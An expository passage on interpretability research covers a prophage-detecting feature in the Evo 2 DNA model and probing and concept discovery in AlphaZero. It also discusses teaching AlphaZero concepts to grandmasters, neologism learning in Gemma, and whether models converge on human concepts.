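*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well f/19746 finds prophages in a wider range of bacteria. The benchmark includes 80 genomes from 47 species, in which experts had located 386 prophages. In some genomes the feature was active on the prophages and quiet elsewhere. In others, it was somewhat active almost everywhere, or active in scattered places unrelated to prophages.

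They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN count the stretches of DNA correctly labeled as prophage and as not prophage, and FP and FN count those wrongly labeled as each. The result is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for guessing. This measure is useful here because most of a bacterial genome isn't prophage, so a program could be right nearly all the time by never reporting one.

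| Method | Average MCC |
|---|---|
| Feature f/19746 | 0.636 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activity | 0.680 |
| geNomad | 0.794 |

A score of 0.636 is impressive for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages. The classifier did only slightly better, although it learned from labelled examples and could use everything in the layer it read. But Lindsey and colleagues processed the output of both methods before scoring it. They adjusted for each genome's usual level of activity, smoothed the signal, joined nearby regions and discarded short ones. This raised the classifier's MCC from 0.439 to 0.680. It probably also raised the feature's score considerably, because the processing is designed to remove the sort of background activity that the feature showed in some genomes.

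Lindsey and colleagues suggest two reasons why the feature works unevenly. Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria to learn what their prophages look like, or it may spread its information about prophages over several features, not just f/19746. The second reason, which resembles the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found for first letters, would explain the missed prophages better than the activity in the wrong places.

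The feature's category may also be broader than "prophage". Bacterial genomes contain other mobile elements, such as genomic islands, which are blocks of genes acquired from other organisms. If the scattered activity fell mainly on these elements, "foreign DNA" would be a better label, and the scores would be low partly because "prophage" is too narrow. If it fell on ordinary bacterial genes, the feature would more likely be a mixture of categories or a poorly learned version of one.

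A separate part of the study gives some idea of how often expert annotations are wrong when predictions disagree with them. Lindsey and colleagues pooled the predictions of 17 trained classifiers, built on several DNA models, and found 305 regions that at least two classifiers had marked as prophage but the experts had not. They did not use feature f/19746 to select these regions. They then examined the genes in each region by hand.

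| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Genomic island or similar element | 47 |
| Unlikely phage | 31 |

Only 7 per cent of the regions were clear omissions from the annotations, and the share would be 37 per cent even if all the possible phages were real. Simon and Zou chose their Nudix example to illustrate a missing label, so it does not show how common missing labels are among a model's apparent errors. In this larger set, where the researchers checked every case, most of the disagreements could not be explained as missing labels.

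Many of the uncertain regions may be the remains of old prophages. Phage DNA loses genes over time, so what remains in a bacterial genome can range from a complete virus to a fragment with one or two recognisable genes. Lindsey and colleagues graded regions largely by the share of genes that code for a virus's structural parts, such as its head and tail. A region with at least 10 per cent counted as a confident phage, and one with between 5 and 10 per cent counted as a possible phage. These cut-offs divide something that varies by degree, as does the five-symptom threshold for diagnosing depression. More complete annotations would add the 22 likely phages, but biologists would still have to decide how much of a virus must remain for its DNA to count as a prophage.

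## Chess concepts that had no human name

A biologist can recognise an unlabelled Nudix box because biologists already have the category, but a program that outplays every human may use categories no expert has. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good place to look for them because it learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Researchers first searched its network for concepts chess players already had, and later for ones they lacked.

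### Probing AlphaZero for familiar concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network estimates how promising each move is and who will win, and the search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied the network alone. Their taxonomy of chess concepts included some, such as king safety and mobility, that programmers had written as formulas in the chess engine Stockfish 8. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops.

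For each concept, they trained a linear probe on AlphaZero's activity for up to 100,000 positions from human games. They scored numerical concepts by the share of variation that the probe could predict in new positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the concept's value in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. Probes on the raw board and on the untrained network served as controls.

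Many concepts were hard to predict until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, and then accuracy rose quickly. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, McGrath and colleagues (2021) predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth of 20 layers onward. They also predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from the difference between the players' counts of each kind of piece, and the weights were close to the conventional piece values. Human labels can't explain these matches, as they might for an image model, because AlphaZero was trained without any.

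The method can find only concepts that someone has already defined. For most of the concepts on their list, accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network, and McGrath and colleagues infer that the list mainly covers what the earlier layers compute. When they split the network's activity into factors without using labels, most of the factors in later layers remained unexplained.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, against 50 to 65 per cent in deeper layers. The researchers describe the deeper representations as alien. But a network may also use a familiar concept in an intermediate step and then discard it, or store it in a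 form that a linear probe can't read. McGrath and colleagues suggest both explanations for a similar fall in AlphaZero.

Probe errors can reveal why a concept doesn't match. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often as part of an exchange. Stockfish's search follows such exchanges to the end, so its evaluation formula doesn't have to account for them. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through one, so its network has to account for what follows. The two programs therefore need somewhat different measures of who is winning.

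### Finding concepts without a list

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and test for one by checking whether teaching it helps someone else with a task. They extracted candidates in three steps:

1. Take two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and find positions where they prefer different moves. These positions are likely to involve something that AlphaZero learned late in training.
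2. For each position, compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with several worse lines that it considered. Ignore pairs that it rates about equally.
3. Find a direction, v, along which the network's activity is higher throughout the preferred line than in the worse ones, using as little total weight as possible.

The condition in the third step is

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at every move compared, where z⁺ is the activity for the preferred line and z⁻ the activity for a worse one. For a plan that works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

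Meeting this condition is weak evidence of a concept. For example, comparing ten positions with their counterparts in three worse lines gives 30 conditions, while a direction in one of the layers studied has 16,384 numbers that can be adjusted to meet them. Some direction will almost always fit, just as Dinga and colleagues could fit brain scans to almost any symptoms, so Schut and colleagues had to filter the candidate directions.

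They first filtered the candidate concepts by whether each could be taught. For each candidate, they collected other positions that met the same condition. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's preferred move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

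As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved less on the concept than students who had trained on examples of it. They also improved less on random positions, so part of the benefit of the concept examples wasn't specific to the concept.

The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on grandmasters' games and on AlphaZero's own. They then measured how well the main directions in each set could rebuild a candidate:

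novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a candidate only if this was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed another 27.1 per cent. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

This score measures novelty in games, not in ideas, because a grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely reach a position that calls for it. The comparison also favours AlphaZero, because the candidates came from its play.

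### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two studied the same ones. The test had three phases:

1. The grandmaster chose moves in four positions for each concept.
2. The grandmaster studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines.
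3. The grandmaster chose moves in new positions for the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues randomly assigned positions to the first and last phases and never told the players which positions belonged together. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
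| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 per cent, but the scores beside it imply 9 points. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This weakened Black's king, so White could later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost. In another example of the same concept, White sacrificed a pawn near its own king to gain space.

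The player who studied this concept went from zero to two correct answers out of four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims, but concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two examples have in common. The direction might therefore be polysemantic or represent a single idea that nobody has yet described.

### Learning a concept or getting practice

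The players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its moves, but the scores don't establish why. After seeing a dozen surprising answers, a player may simply start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas.

The paper describes no control group of grandmasters. Because each player studied different concepts, the researchers could also have tested each one on concepts that only another player had studied. If the players had improved just as much on those, general practice would be the better explanation.

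The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 correct answers per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 answers. No set of whole-number changes that fits those results has a standard error across concepts below about 0.3. The average gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that a larger study is needed to draw statistical conclusions.

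Better-controlled experiments show that people can learn a strategy from a machine. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), successive generations of players learned a task from earlier ones. Some populations began with machine players that had discovered a strategy of deliberately accepting losses, while the control populations were entirely human. People who could learn directly from the machines earned about 405 more in rewards than the controls. Three generations later, the advantage was still about 229. But many players could also describe the strategy in words, so the idea may already have been familiar to them, even if the setting was new.

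A lesson can also fail because the explanation is poor. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who worked out a strategy for themselves with others who read an explanation of it. Explanations generated by a language model gave no detectable benefit. Explanations written by experts helped in one task, among participants who had started well and read attentively. The chess players' lack of improvement on five concepts could mean that the concepts were beyond them, or that AlphaZero's lines were a poor way to teach them.

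### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught their concepts without naming them. Hewitt and colleagues think new names would help, because existing words encourage people to assume a machine's concept is the same as their own. Researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new label, such as "sentiment-M", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has investigated.

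They think a useful word must be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys almost nothing. They compare the overly specific word to a complete description of a network's calculations, and "thing" to a record of its inputs and outputs. A good new word should also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

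The researchers create a new word for a language model by adding an entry to its vocabulary and training only that entry's embedding. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves as before unless someone uses the word. The training data pair each request containing the word with a preferred response and a rejected one.

Two of their experiments taught human concepts to Google's Gemma model. In the first, they asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits when asked in ordinary words, but often did when the new word replaced "ensure" in the instruction. In the second, Gemma had to guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9, and nearly always guessed 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, its chance of having found the number was only about 20 per cent, whereas random guessing would reach 69 per cent after ten. A new word trained to elicit different responses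 made Gemma much more likely to find the number.

In a third experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on responses that Gemma itself had rated highly or poorly. With the new word in place of "good", requests for "extremely good" answers produced responses that Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The second kind of request could produce a refusal, which gives people a clue to what Gemma rates poorly. But the experiment didn't test whether anyone could use the new word to predict Gemma's ratings.

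Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, but say the description would be too long for regular use. Their argument therefore supports the practical need for new words better than it supports the claim in their title that people can't understand AI with existing ones.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a newer Gemma model to explain words it had learned in this way. They tested each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word, and measured how much of the intended change in behaviour it produced:

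effect = (result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

Across seven concepts, the new words averaged 92 per cent. Longer explanations, which another model had condensed from Gemma's answers, averaged 83 per cent, and the best single synonyms averaged 39 per cent. Ordinary language therefore conveyed most of what the new words did, although people had chosen all seven concepts.

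Gemma offered an unexpected synonym, "lack", for a word that it had learned from single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the responses of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. To confirm that, researchers would need to make the same request of people, who might also give shorter answers.

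They also trained a word for answers that a stronger model would consider more probable, a property with no everyday name. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when given the word and 28 per cent when given five examples instead. Other follow-up work has concentrated on controlling models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) presents new words as a way to steer a model while training fewer parameters than fine-tuning does, and *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains new words from definitions alone. These studies show that models can learn new words, but they provide little evidence about whether people can learn a model's concepts through those words.

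### Whether models and people converge on the same concepts

New words would matter less if capable models eventually arrived at human concepts on their own. The natural abstraction hypothesis, from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect this. It proposes that some summaries of the world, such as the temperature of a gas rather than the position of every molecule, keep most of the information that matters at a distance, so many kinds of mind would find it useful to learn the same ones.

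In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by treating images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality.

Much of the evidence that models converge comes from comparing which inputs they place close together. If two models share four of the five pictures they place closest to a picture of a whale, the overlap is 0.8. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of inputs, including the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says that researchers disagree about what the models are converging on.

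In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models and the choice of layers can inflate similarity scores, and corrected for this by comparing the scores with those from shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the growth in global similarity, but larger models still had more neighbours in common. The distances between neighbours did not align in the same way. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that applying the correction to the best score across layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

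Two models can place the same items near each other and still group them into different categories. For example, both could place dolphins next to whales, while only one groups whales with fish at a broader level.

Some similarity may also have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On a global measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Models can therefore look alike because they share an architecture, though trained models may still have learned something in common that untrained ones lack.

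Shared text is another possible cause. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models reliably grouped concepts that people associate with each other, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. This suggests the models had learned which words occur together more than they had learned a common set of meanings.

AlphaZero avoids this problem because it learned from no human text or games, so its match with human piece values is some of the best evidence for convergence. McGrath and colleagues also found that human concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run. But of four runs, two strongly preferred one reply for Black to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, and two preferred another. Many experts consider the replies equally good. The rules of chess may lead different learners to the same basic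 concepts while leaving other choices open.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between people and machines to widen as machines become superhuman. Greater ability alone wouldn't show this, since a machine might just apply familiar concepts to more positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that superhuman play can come from computing power alone. If different models converged on the same concepts, that wouldn't prove the concepts correct either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from such convergence, since models might share a spurious correlation. If every model grouped whales with fish, we still wouldn't know whether the group represented "sea animal" or merely "whale or fish".

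### What teachability adds as a test

Most tests described so far compare a feature with categories that people already have, whereas a teachability test allows for categories they can learn. Freiesleben counts a concept as human once someone can use it and communicate about it. The grandmasters may have met the first condition, but nobody has shown that they met the second. One could test the second by asking a grandmaster to teach the concept to another player without AlphaZero's help.

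Teachability alone can't show that a feature stands for one thing, because people can learn a mixture. Anyone could learn from examples that Inception v1's polysemantic neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Schut and colleagues split their examples at random between lessons and tests, which wouldn't expose the problem because learners would see both kinds in the lessons. A stricter test would be to teach people one kind of example and test them on another, much as Jaegwon Kim asked whether evidence about jadeite carries over to nephrite. If studying the bishop manoeuvre helped players find the pawn sacrifice, that would be good evidence that AlphaZero's concept is one thing and not a mixture.

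The test also misses concepts that people can't learn. In the 2023 preprint of their study, Schut and colleagues describe AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their experiment can support this only for the concepts they taught, which they had already tested to check that another network could learn them. Some concepts might depend on patterns too faint for people to see, like the noise that makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Others might require weighing hundreds of details at once.

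Hewitt and colleagues say that a successful new word should refer to something just beyond its users' current understanding. That is sensible advice for choosing what to teach, but a concept can affect a model's behaviour even if nobody can understand it yet. Researchers could look for such concepts by giving people and a student network the same examples. If only the network learned to handle new cases, and removing the concept's direction from the original model changed its moves in those cases, the model would probably be using a concept that people can't yet learn.
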